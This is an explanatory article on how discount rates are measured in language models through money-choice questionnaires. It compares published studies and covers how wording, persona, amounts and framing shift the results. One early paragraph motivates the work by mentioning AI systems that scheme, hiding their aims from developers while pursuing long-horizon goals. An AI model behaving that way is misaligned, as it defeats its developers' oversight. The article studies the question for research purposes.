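# How prompt wording, persona and language change the time preferences measured in language models

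## How a time preference is measured from choices

Time preference is how much less an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year. Economists and psychologists have long tried to measure this preference because it bears on saving, schooling, dieting and drug use. They usually express it as a discount rate, which they estimate by asking people to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers now give the same choices to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues. The models mostly answer, and researchers can calculate discount rates from their answers too. Those rates change with the wording of the question, the role the prompt assigns and the language of the prompt.

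Researchers are interested in the time preferences of language models partly because of AI safety. A model that schemes hides its aims from its developers while working towards them, so it must give weight to outcomes after its current task ends. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) contrast the risks of short-sighted systems with those of systems able to scheme over long horizons. As one measure of how heavily language models weigh the future, they use a money questionnaire designed for people. The rate it produces may not reflect a model's own aims.

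### The choice and the indifference point

The basic question offers a choice between a smaller, earlier reward (the sooner option) and a larger, delayed one (the later option). In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices of this kind, such as 1000 units in one month or 1500 units in thirteen months.

A single choice gives only a bound on the discount rate. Someone who takes 1000 now over 1500 in a year wants more than 50 percent extra for waiting. To find out how much more, the researcher varies the later amount until the respondent switches between the two options. The indifference point is the later amount that is worth as much to the respondent as the sooner amount. If it is 2000 here, a year's delay halves the value of a reward, and the yearly discount rate is 100 percent.

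### Two discount curves

To carry that result over to other delays, the researcher needs a formula for how value falls with time. The exponential model takes off the same proportion for every year of waiting. A reward A that arrives in t years has the present value

V = A / (1 + δ)^t

where δ is the yearly discount rate. The hyperbolic model, which psychologists prefer, has

V = A / (1 + kD)

where D is the delay in days and k is the rate per day. Under this curve value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

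The two models make different predictions about whether a person will stick to a plan. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.02 who is offered $50 now or $80 in 60 days values the $80 at 80/2.2, about $36, and takes the $50. If both rewards are delayed by another 180 days, the $50 is worth 50/4.6, or $10.87, and the $80 is worth 80/5.8, or $13.79, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $80. As the dates approach, the preference switches back to the $50. The switch happens when the $50 is 50 days away and each reward is worth $25.

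An exponential chooser never changes their mind in this way. The extra 60 days multiply the value of the later reward by 1/(1 + δ)^(60/365) whether they start tomorrow or in ten years, because the wait until the sooner date, D, discounts both rewards equally and cancels when one value is divided by the other. In the hyperbolic model, D does not cancel. The factor is (1 + kD)/(1 + k(D + 60)), which approaches 1 as D grows, so 60 more days hardly matter to someone who already faces a long wait. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) also state in *Measuring Time Preferences* that if the discount depends only on how far off the reward is, the exponential curve is the only one that never produces a change of mind.

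People seem to follow something closer to the hyperbola. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, fitted both equations to choices by smokers, ex-smokers and people who had never smoked, and the hyperbolic one fitted better in 74 of 89 comparisons. Behavioural economists often use a compromise, the "quasi-hyperbolic" model, which Cheung (2024) describes in *Time Preference* as exponential except for one additional discount on everything that is not available immediately. This is why Goli and Singh put the sooner reward a month away. The additional discount then applies to both rewards and doesn't affect the choice between them, so an exponential rate is more likely to describe the answers.

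The δ that corresponds to a given k depends on the delay. A chooser with k = 0.006 values a reward a year away at 1/3.19 of its amount, which corresponds to a δ of 219 percent. For a reward 30 days away, the same chooser's annualised δ is about 650 percent.

### Other reasons to take the money now

Pure time preference means giving an outcome, such as a meal or an hour of pain, less weight just because it comes later. A choice between sums of money reflects this preference along with several other things.

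Economists worry most about interest. Anyone who can borrow at 10 percent should take $1,120 next year over $1,000 today, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $1,000 now, spend it, repay $1,100 next year and still have $20 left. Even a very patient person who can earn 15 percent on savings should take the $1,000 today and deposit it. Cohen and colleagues explain that in this textbook case, the experiment measures the market interest rate and reveals little or nothing about patience. They add that people can receive money at one time and enjoy it at another. For example, a 20-year-old who spreads a $100 windfall over a lifetime, as is optimal in the standard theory, consumes about a penny more per day.

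Respondents do not always behave as the theory predicts, but the evidence that they spend money as soon as they receive it is also weak. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales in which some participants chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later. More than half of these participants then took over two weeks to cash it, so a desire to spend the money immediately is unlikely to explain their choice.

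Inflation and urgent need also give people reasons to prefer the sooner option. Next year's $100 buys less, and a person with rent due on Friday may turn down an excellent return without being generally impatient. Krupka and Stephens, whose work Cohen and colleagues also review, followed 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974 and found that the rates implied by their choices rose by 35 percentage points, while the rates of households whose finances improved fell. They attribute these changes to inflation and tight budgets, which seems more plausible than people across the country becoming less patient within two years.

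Respondents who doubt that the later payment will arrive will choose the sooner one and look impatient even if they are not. Cheung therefore advises experimenters to make both payments equally credible and equally easy to collect.

A subtler problem is that twice the money may not be twice as good. Cheung gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. This person may dislike waiting, but may also not much want a second apple. Someone indifferent between 1000 now and 1500 in a year has a δ of 50 percent if value is proportional to the amount, but only 22 percent if value grows with the square root of the amount. Goli and Singh do not correct for this, and economists disagree about how large the correction should be. It lowers discount rates substantially when economists use gambles to estimate how value grows with the amount, but almost disappears when they use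 choices over time, because they then find that value is close to proportional.

A language model has no living expenses, but people who have them wrote much of the text it learned from. When a model choosing between payments answers only "(1)", a researcher can't tell whether it discounted the later payment for the delay itself or allowed for inflation or the risk that the payer would default.

### Instruments built for people

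Economists typically measure time preferences with a price list, a series of choices in which one amount changes step by step. Cohen and colleagues give the example of choosing between $10 today and $11 tomorrow, then between $10 today and $12 tomorrow, then $13. A consistent respondent starts with the sooner option and switches to the later one at some row. The indifference point lies between that row and the one before it.

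*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a list in cents that varies the sooner amount instead of the later one. The later option stays at 20 cents in four weeks, while the sooner option, paid three weeks earlier, falls from 20 cents to 13. Suppose a respondent accepts 18 cents but would rather wait than take 17. That switch puts the annualised δ between 520 and 1,570 percent. Small sums and short delays produce very high yearly rates, and a one-cent step leaves a wide gap between the bounds.

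Another format is the matching task, in which the respondent states what amount in a year would be as good as $100 now. This gives an indifference point from one question, but Cohen and colleagues report that price lists tend to give higher rates than matching does. A person's measured rate therefore also depends on the question format.

Psychologists more often use a fixed questionnaire. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) asked 56 heroin addicts and 60 people of similar age to choose repeatedly between a smaller reward immediately ($11 to $80) and a larger one ($25 to $85) after a delay of between a week and six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of winning a reward they had chosen. The addicts' discount rates averaged twice those of the comparison group. Kirby's 27-item questionnaire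 is now used well beyond addiction research, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it to language models.

Each item has its own k, the value at which its two options are worth the same. For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, k is (55/54 − 1)/117, or 0.00016, and only an extremely patient person would wait. For $11 today or $30 in seven days, k is 0.25, and only a very impatient person would take the $11. The respondent's own k must lie between the highest item's k at which they took the money immediately and the lowest at which they waited. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of patients after anaesthesia that used a nine-item version, takes the geometric midpoint of those two values (the square root of their product). If the values are 0.006 and 0.016, the score is 0.0098.

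The full version repeats nine levels of k at three reward sizes. At the level where k is about 0.006, the small item offers $19 now or $25 in 53 days, the medium one $40 now or $55 in 62 days, and the large one $55 now or $75 in 61 days. Researchers can therefore check whether people discount large amounts less steeply than small ones. The overall score is the geometric mean of the k values for the three sizes. Nine items leave ten places to switch, so each reward size has ten choice patterns, each assigned one k, as *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting* describes. The scale is coarse because neighbouring levels differ by a factor of about 2.5 on average, and one changed answer can move the score for that size by as much.

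Respondents also contradict themselves. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* excludes anyone with fewer than 80 percent consistent answers from the analysis, treating that person's rate as impossible to estimate.

Nobody can pay a language model, so the rewards it chooses between are hypothetical. This is a less serious problem than economists used to assume, at least for human respondents. Cheung cites a meta-analysis that found no effect of hypothetical rewards on estimated impatience, although he still recommends real payment where it is feasible.

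### Fitting a rate to noisy answers

Discarding inconsistent respondents is one way to deal with noise. The alternative is to build the noise into the model. Goli and Singh use a random utility model, in which the option with the higher value is more likely to win but does not always win. Write S for the value of the sooner option and L for the value of the later one, both discounted exponentially. Then

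P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

The parameter μ measures how noisy the choices are. The chooser almost always takes the more valuable option when μ is close to zero, and is nearly equally likely to take either option when μ is very large.

This example uses a choice between 1000 units in one month and 1500 in thirteen months, with illustrative values of δ = 1.83 (183 percent a year) and μ = 0.5. Both rewards are at least a month away, and that shared month cancels, so both can be valued at the sooner date. The later reward is then worth 1500/2.83, or about 530. The exponent 1/μ is 2, so the probability of choosing the sooner reward is 1000²/(1000² + 530²), or about 78 percent. The same calculation with Goli and Singh's other amounts for the twelve-month gap gives the following.

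| Later amount | Worth at the sooner date | Chance of choosing the sooner option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1050 | 371 | 88% |
| 1100 | 389 | 87% |
| 1250 | 442 | 84% |
| 1500 | 530 | 78% |
| 1750 | 618 | 72% |
| 2000 | 707 | 67% |
| 3000 | 1060 | 47% |

The indifference point is 2830, where the chance is exactly one half.

The researcher estimates δ and μ from the respondent's choices. For any candidate pair of values, the formula gives the probability of each choice the respondent made. The researcher adds up the logarithms of those probabilities and searches for the pair with the highest total. One question is never enough to determine both values. If the respondent chooses the sooner option 78 percent of the time when the later amount is 1500, then δ = 1.83 with μ = 0.5 and δ = 4.34 with μ = 1 both fit perfectly. Their predictions differ only at other amounts. At 3000, the first pair predicts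 47 percent sooner choices and the second predicts 64 percent.

Rearranging the formula makes plain what the fitted rate is. With t for the years between the two dates,

ln(P(sooner) / P(later)) = (1/μ) × [t × ln(1 + δ) − ln(later amount / sooner amount)]

Delay therefore has the weight ln(1 + δ)/μ and amount has the weight 1/μ. Dividing the first by the second cancels μ and leaves ln(1 + δ), so the discount rate depends on the ratio of sensitivity to delay to sensitivity to amount. A prompt that makes a respondent less sensitive to the amounts will raise δ even if sensitivity to delay stays the same.

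The ratio is meaningless if the amounts don't affect the choices. Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5's share of later choices stayed roughly flat as the interest offered rose from 5 to 200 percent a year, and they did not estimate a discount rate for it. Newer models can have a similar problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) plots the fitted probability of a later choice against the delay and the premium for waiting. This probability should rise steadily with the premium and fall steadily with the delay, but it did not follow this pattern for most of the models tested, including several that reason before they answer. Software will still return a δ for such data, so it helps to check the plot before relying on the estimate.

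### What a language model's answer is

People's choices are noisy because their attention wavers, they answer carelessly and they differ from one another. Much of the noise in a language model's answers comes from deliberate random sampling. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of "(1)" is therefore one random draw, and finding out how often the model gives that answer requires asking the same question repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation.

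A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable continuation, so a model with a 78 percent probability of choosing the sooner option would choose it on every run. Goli and Singh left the temperature at its default of 1. When the answer is one of two single symbols, temperature has the same effect as μ. Doubling the temperature halves the logarithm of the odds, which doubles the fitted μ and leaves δ unchanged.

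The number of times a model is asked each question affects how precise the estimate is. Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 each question 100 times, but asked GPT-4 only ten times because it cost about thirty times as much. If the true chance of a sooner choice is 78 percent, ten draws can easily show six sooner choices or nine. Pooling answers across questions reduces this noise, and they combined nine delays with seven interest rates in each of 22 languages. But a hundred draws from one model all come from a single distribution, so their spread doesn't measure how much a hundred people would differ.

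The distribution of a model's answers depends on everything in the prompt, including the amounts and dates, the instructions, the order of the options and any earlier turns of the conversation. In Goli and Singh's trials, the model sometimes replied that, as an AI, it had no preferences. They therefore wrote its consent to take part in a survey into the conversation history and sampled only what followed. Their proportions come from a model that has just agreed to act as a paid survey participant. When a whole price list is presented in one prompt, each answer also depends on the other choices in the list and on the answers the model has already written.

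## Why published discount rates for language models disagree

Goli and Singh found GPT-4 much less patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to newer models and found them much more patient than people. The human rates explain only part of this conflict, as they differ more between the two comparisons than the models' rates do. Some models also answer in a way that no discount rate can describe.

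### How the studies posed the choice

Goli and Singh's sooner option is always 1000 tokens in one month. The later option arrives 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months after that, and its amount depends on a yearly interest rate of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 or 200 percent:

later amount = 1000 × (1 + interest rate)^(months of extra delay / 12)

The amounts run from 1,004 tokens (5 percent a year for one month) to 27,000 tokens (200 percent a year for three years). Tokens let the researchers ask the same question in 22 languages without changing the currency. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

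Under this formula, someone who discounts exponentially and answers without noise takes the later option whenever the interest rate is above their δ, however long the delay. They wait at four of the seven interest rates, or 57 percent of the time, if their δ is 28 percent, and only at the top rate, or 14 percent of the time, if it is between 100 and 200 percent. GPT-4 chose the later option 16 percent of the time, and more often when the interest rate was higher. Its fitted δ was roughly 170 to 220 percent a year, depending on the language group.

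Goli and Singh cite seven human studies over similar periods, all with estimated discount rates below 100 percent. They chose their interest rates based on those studies, so GPT-4's discount rate is at the edge of the range they tested. If the discount rate δ is above 200 percent, no question offers enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

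GPT-4 also looked impatient in a study that varied the immediate sum instead. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered models a choice between $1000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a sum between $0 and $1000 immediately. They put each of 217 combinations to a model 100 times. For each delay, they took the present value of the $1000 to be the immediate sum at which the model chose to wait half the time, and they fitted a hyperbola to these values. They report that all the language models discounted more steeply than people, but this covers only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, because the other six models failed a basic test of whether they could do the task.

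Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments in *CogBench* and reached a third conclusion about GPT-4, that it behaved much as people do on the discounting task. Google's PaLM 2 was short-sighted and Anthropic's Claude was far-sighted. The scores are scaled so that random choice is 0 and the average person is 1, so they are not discount rates and can't be included in the comparison below.

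Rios-Sialer and colleagues used Kirby's 27 items, each a choice between a dollar amount today and a larger one later. With no role in the prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025, while the larger Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude all had a k of 0.0016. Qwen3-4B's k was higher, at 0.0041, when the prompt gave it the role of a heroin patient. The people in Kirby's comparison group averaged 0.013.

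Those people discounted five to eight times as steeply as the models, but a difference of only about five to seven answers out of 27 would produce that gap. The questionnaire's scale is coarse, so changing one answer at each of the three reward sizes moves the overall score by a factor of about 2.5.

### The rates in one unit

The hyperbolic and exponential models give the same value at a one-year delay when δ = 365k, so a k of 0.0016 corresponds to a δ of 58 percent. Each study published only one of the two figures, so the other figure in this table is calculated from it.

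| Respondents | Published as | k per day | δ at a one-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in two Danish studies that Goli and Singh cite | δ | 0.0007–0.0008 | 25–28% |
| Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k | 0.0016 | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k | 0.0025 | 91% |
| GPT-4 (Goli and Singh) | δ | 0.0047–0.0061 | 172–221% |
| Kirby's comparison group | k | 0.013 | 475% |

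Every model in the table discounts more steeply than the Danes and less steeply than Kirby's comparison group. GPT-4 discounts at least six times as steeply as the Danes and less than half as steeply as Kirby's group. Claude looks extremely patient next to Kirby's group but discounts about twice as steeply as the Danes. If each team had used the other's human benchmark, it would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether models are more patient than people.

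The choice of a one-year delay affects the comparison, because a hyperbolic curve flattens over long delays and can cross an exponential one. Kirby's longest delays are about six months, while Goli and Singh's run to three years. A reward three years away is worth 4.4 percent of its amount with GPT-4's δ of 183 percent, and 6.6 percent with the k of 0.013 for Kirby's group. The curves cross at a little under two and a half years, so over three years GPT-4 would be less patient than Kirby's group if the group's curve held that far out, which the questionnaire never tested.

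### How much the human benchmark explains

Human rates vary this much largely because the questions differ. Kirby's questions offer rewards of at most $85, short waits and the alternative of money today, all of which raise the rates measured in people. Goli and Singh matched their human studies on the length of the delays and put the sooner reward a month away, so the low human rates are the better comparison for their experiment. Kirby's group is the natural comparison for models that answered Kirby's questions. Each team made a reasonable choice, and both results can be true, because whether a model is less patient than people depends on the questions.

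That explains most of the contradiction between the headlines, but it doesn't explain the models' own rates. People show higher rates on Kirby's questions than on questions about larger sums over longer periods. The models show the reverse, with rates of 58 to 91 percent on Kirby's questions and around 200 percent on Goli and Singh's. Neither team gave its models the other's questions, so the reversal could be due to differences between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of 2026, or to models responding differently from people to small sums and short delays.

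The result of Ross and colleagues is harder to attribute to the benchmark. They took their human curve from a 1991 experiment by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross and followed its design, so people and models faced much the same choices. The three models still discounted more steeply. They also make the stronger claim that the models' discounting is irrational, though they acknowledge that economists have no agreed rational discount rate for money, because it depends on things like the interest rate.

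Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found a large disagreement within a single model. They kept the immediate sum and the delay of each Kirby item and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model's answer flipped. Each flip point gives its own k, and a respondent with one stable k would produce the same value every time. Qwen3-4B's answer flipped on 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018, a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.657. The median corresponds to about 657 percent a year, against 91 percent when the same model filled in the questionnaire. The model is therefore more patient than Kirby's comparison group when measured by the questionnaire and less patient when measured by the flip points. Qwen3-8B's answer flipped on only eight items.

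The same team got a third result in another experiment with much larger sums, where Qwen3-4B chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years. A hyperbolic chooser with the model's questionnaire k of 0.0025 would value these at about $13,700 and $9,900 and take the $20,000. Qwen3-4B took the larger sum 97 percent of the time. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so a shift in this direction is normal. But a k from a questionnaire about sums under $100 is a poor guide to what the model will choose when the sums are much larger.

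### When no discount rate fits

GPT-3.5 has no fitted discount rate because its choices didn't respond to the interest offered. It chose the later option about 22 percent of the time whether the interest was 5 percent or 200 percent. GPT-4 chose the later option more often when the interest was higher, but only 16 percent of the time overall, so GPT-3.5 looks slightly more patient if those shares alone are compared.

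Goli and Singh used a regression to test whether larger later rewards were chosen more often. Across all the questions, they were chosen slightly less often, probably because the largest rewards came with the longest waits. Among questions with the same delay and language, an extra 1000 tokens in the later reward raised the chance of waiting by a tenth of a percentage point, no more than the standard error.

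No discount rate δ reproduces this pattern. Without noise, a δ above 200 percent means never waiting, a δ below 5 percent means always waiting, and any δ in between means the answer changes at some interest rate. Adding noise to the discounting model doesn't help much, because estimating δ requires dividing by the weight on amount, which is close to zero here.

Suppose that, with a twelve-month gap, the share of later choices rose only from 21 percent at the lowest interest rate to 23 percent at the highest. The choice model can fit this only with a noise parameter μ of 9 and a δ of about 16 million percent a year. If the share rose even less, both estimates would be higher, without limit. It would be wrong to read this δ as extreme impatience, because the respondent isn't weighing the amounts at all and still chooses the later payment more than one time in five.

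Goli and Singh tested whether GPT-3.5 was simply unable to compare numbers by offering it 1000 tokens or a larger sum, from 1041 to 7376, on the same date. It picked the larger sum 74 percent of the time. They conclude that its preferences are "lexicographic", meaning that the date comes first and the amount matters only when the dates are the same.

The label "lexicographic" is partly right. GPT-3.5 picked the larger sum about three times in four when the dates matched and about one time in five when the larger sum came later, so the date clearly mattered more than the amount. But a true lexicographic chooser would always take the earlier sum, and would take the larger one when the dates matched. GPT-3.5 did neither reliably. According to Goli and Singh's regression, its chance of picking the larger of two sums on the same date rose only from about 71 percent when the sums were nearly equal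 to about 79 percent when the choice was between 1000 and 7376.

Goli and Singh allow for randomness by loosening the definition of a dictionary ordering. They require only that amounts affect the choice when the dates match and have no effect when the dates differ. That is too loose, because a respondent who tossed a coin whenever the dates differed would qualify. They also report that GPT-3.5's answers depended on the length of the delay, which doesn't fit a dictionary ordering, where the earlier date is always chosen, however short the delay. It is safer to say that GPT-3.5 leaned towards the sooner option, ignored the size of the reward for waiting and made a lot of mistakes.

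Several other models of that period failed Ross and colleagues' test. A slightly later version of GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 failed because they sometimes preferred $0 now to money in the future. Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2 failed because the value they put on $1000 didn't fall steadily with the delay. Even models that passed didn't always yield a useful rate. The hyperbola explained 99 percent of the variation in GPT-4's present values but only 57 percent for Gemini, so Gemini's k is a poor summary of its choices.

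Without a check like this, such failures are easy to miss, because a score for far-sightedness does not reveal them. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe the chat version of Llama 2 70B as far-sighted. Ross and colleagues ran a compressed copy of the same model and found that it preferred nothing now to money later. The compression may partly explain this preference.

A model's choices can be reasonable even if they don't change with the amount offered. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had 30 models choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger reward in ten years, which they raised from $100,000 to $300,000 and $500,000. Most of the models hardly reacted, but many were already choosing the later reward nearly every time. A patient respondent would do the same, since even $100,000 amounts to a return of about 18 percent a year. If the share of later choices stays near 0 or 100 percent, the questions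 may simply have been too easy. GPT-5.4 did react, choosing the later reward 62.5 percent of the time at $100,000 and 100 percent of the time at $300,000.

Kirby's questionnaire is bad at detecting respondents who ignore either the delay or the amounts, because its items offer smaller premiums for longer delays. A respondent who waits for any premium above 15 percent, whatever the delay, gives perfectly consistent answers and gets a k of 0.0016. So does one who accepts any wait of up to 100 days, whatever the amounts. Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B also scored 0.0016. Their answers were 93 percent consistent, so they probably didn't follow either rule exactly, but the questionnaire can't rule out that they followed one approximately.

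*Sparks of Rationality* separates the two influences better. Its trials include seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, each combined with six pairs of dates within six weeks. Others offer $25, $55 or $85 after a delay of one week to six months, against a smaller sum today. The prompt even tells the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. The researchers then fit

log-odds of choosing the later option = b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium

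where the premium is the percentage by which the later amount exceeds the sooner one. Ordinary discounting means a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium to keep the choice evenly balanced.

Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, was among the many models that failed this check: the premium it required fell as the delay grew. Taken literally, this means it values a dollar in three months more than a dollar in one week. General trouble with numbers probably doesn't explain the result, because when the same model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' k of 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B comes from direct answers without reasoning, so the two results describe the model under different conditions. Still, readers couldn't tell from that k alone that the model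 might require a smaller premium for a longer delay.

Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, though it discounted only weakly over short periods. Switching reasoning on or off also changed the size of those premiums, so even this model has at least two discount rates.

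## Amounts, currencies and the wording of gains and losses

In both the exponential and the hyperbolic model, a choice doesn't depend on whether the sums are $10 and $15 or $10,000 and $15,000, or on whether an option spells out that it pays nothing later. People's choices do depend on such details, and psychologists have named several of these effects. A 2025 preprint, *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, tested language models for four of them and found three.

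### Larger sums and losses

The magnitude effect is the tendency to discount large amounts less steeply than small ones. Someone who takes $10 today over $15 in a year may wait when the sums are $10,000 and $15,000, although the return is 50 percent both times. A clean test multiplies both amounts by the same number and keeps the dates the same. Coda-Forno and colleagues do this in their prompts, with $500 now or $550 in 12 months in one set and $5000 now or $5500 in 12 months in another.

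The preprint found that language models became more patient as the amounts grew. Other evidence for this effect is weaker. Qwen3-4B was much more willing to wait for $100,000 than its answers about sums under $100 would predict. However, Rios-Sialer and colleagues had also lengthened the delays from months to years, which may account for part of the change. *Sparks of Rationality* also varies the size of the later amount, but most of the models it tests have no meaningful discount rates to compare.

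The sign effect is the tendency to discount gains more steeply than losses. For example, a person might insist on $130 in a year to give up $100 now, which is a yearly discount rate (δ) of 30 percent. The same person might pay at most $105 in a year to put off a $100 bill due now, a δ of 5 percent. The preprint found this effect in language models too.

It is easy to produce a sign effect by accident, because with losses the impatient choice is to wait. Someone with a δ of 20 percent takes $500 now over $550 in a year. If the same sums are bills, that person puts off the payment, since $550 in a year is equivalent to only $458 today. Coda-Forno and colleagues include a question like this, in which the model can pay $500 now or $550 in 12 months. No single discount rate leads to "now" for both the gain and the loss, because taking the $500 requires a δ above 10 percent and paying it requires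 a δ below 10 percent. A model that always answers "now" will therefore appear to discount gains more than losses. In their example prompts "now" is also always the first option, so always picking the first option would give the same result. One check is to offer a bill of $500 now or $400 in a year, which anyone weighing the amounts should put off.

Wording can also make the same outcome look like a gain or a loss. A shop can charge $110 and take $10 off for payment today, or charge $100 and add $10 for payment next month. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested such rewording on risky choices without delays. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the scenario described what would be lost than when it described what would be saved. The gap was smaller in all six models after they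 had read two cards of information about the options, though Chandramouli and Gernand warn that part of the drop may come from the change in prompt format. Shifts this large suggest that a study of the sign effect should word its gain and loss questions as similarly as possible, because a reaction to words like "lose" may otherwise be mistaken for a difference in patience.

### Zeros and cents

The hidden-zero effect is a change in preference caused by stating a zero payment that an option usually leaves implicit. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of people who are indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks, but tend to prefer the £120 when the first option reads "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks". Adding "£0 today" to the £120 option doesn't change their preference.

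The paper attributes this to people spreading limited attention over the whole period an option seems to cover. "£100 today" covers a single moment. Adding the zero extends that to 25 weeks, almost all of them without a payment, so the £100 gets less weight. The £120 option already covers 25 weeks, so mentioning today's zero doesn't lengthen it.

Language models showed a hidden-zero effect in the preprint. Because the human effect is one-sided, adding "£0 today" to the later option would be a useful control. Adding any phrase to an option might make a model less likely to choose it, because the option is longer or reads oddly. If "£0 today" reduced choices of the later option as much as the corresponding phrase reduced choices of the sooner one, the extra words would probably be the cause.

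In the less well-known decimal effect, people discount round amounts, such as $25.00, more steeply than amounts with odd cents, such as $25.12. The language models in the preprint didn't show this effect. They also discounted exponentially, whereas people's choices usually fit a hyperbola better. The preprint presents these two differences as a sign that the models were not simply reproducing published findings about human decisions.

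That argument is weaker than it looks, because the decimal effect is much less famous than the magnitude effect. A model that repeated psychology findings from its training data might well reproduce only the magnitude effect. Exponential discounting is harder to explain this way, since behavioural economics textbooks cover hyperbolic discounting, but a model could have picked up exponential discounting from finance textbooks, which teach it as the correct way to value a future payment.

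The preprint offers its own explanation, based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or phrase inside a language model, arranged so that expressions with related meanings tend to get similar lists. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the preprint's analysis, large sums of money lie closer than small ones to words about delay and the future. On this account a large amount pulls the model towards the later option because the two are neighbours in meaning.

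This fits the magnitude effect well. It is less clear how it would explain the hidden zero, because the extra phrase puts a future date into the *sooner* option, which should, if anything, make that option the better match for large sums. The closeness is also only a correlation. Texts about mortgages and pensions contain large sums, distant dates and advice to be patient, so a model could learn both the association and the patience from the same passages without one causing the other. A stronger test would change only the embedding of an amount and see whether the choices change.

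### Moving both dates into the future

People often change their choice between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount of time, which an exponential discounter would not do. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a 1994 experiment in which Green and colleagues offered people $20 now or $50 in three months, then added a week to both dates. Across questions like this one, the added delay led people to switch from the smaller reward to the larger.

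Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models a textbook test of preference reversal. The first scenario offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the second $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Both scenarios were in the same prompt, with instructions to treat them separately and to give a confidence level and a short explanation with each choice. The team ran the prompt 100 times on each model. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed in the human way every time, choosing $100 today in the first scenario but $110 in 31 days in the second. Llama 3 70B did so 93 times, and GPT-4 never did.

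A hyperbolic curve can produce this reversal only if it is very steep. Taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow requires a hyperbolic parameter (k) above 0.1 per day, more than 60 times the 0.0016 that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured for a later Claude model. An exponential chooser who made the same choice would be refusing 10 percent interest a day, which would turn $1 into more than $1 quadrillion within a year. The quasi-hyperbolic model needs much less discounting. If the chooser takes a little over 9 percent off anything that doesn't arrive today and hardly discounts otherwise, tomorrow's $110 is worth just under $100. When both payments are moved a month into the future, they lose the same 9 percent, so the chooser prefers the $110.

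This also suggests how the reversals could be compatible with the exponential discounting in the preprint. A chooser that values everything after today 10 percent less, as a one-off reduction, would follow an exponential curve fairly closely over months and years but still reverse on a question about today and tomorrow. But the two studies may just have tested models that behave differently.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran a broader test. They put 20 models in the role of managers in 200 business situations, such as a clinical operations manager deciding on a drug trial, and generated five tests per situation for each of 30 biases. In the test for hyperbolic discounting, one version offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and the other moves both far into the future. The models saw the two versions in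 separate conversations, reasoned freely and then picked a point on a seven-point scale. In its usual form the score is

score = (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer for the near dates, a₂ is the answer for the distant dates, and a higher number means a stronger preference for the smaller reward.

The average score over the 20 models was 0.24, which is hard to convert into a number of reversals because the score also counts small movements along the scale. A step from 4 to 3 gives 0.25, so a model that took this step in every test would score about the same as one that swung from 7 to 1 in two or three tests out of ten and didn't move in the rest. A one-point step also counts for more lower on the scale, giving 0.5 from 2 to 1 but only 0.14 from 7 to 6. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.86, so it must have swung nearly all the way in nearly every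 test. A score near zero can mean either steady preferences or no preferences, because random answers also average zero. GPT-4o mini scored 0.03 and the smallest Llama 3.2 scored 0.00, but the Llama model failed to choose any option in a third of all the tests.

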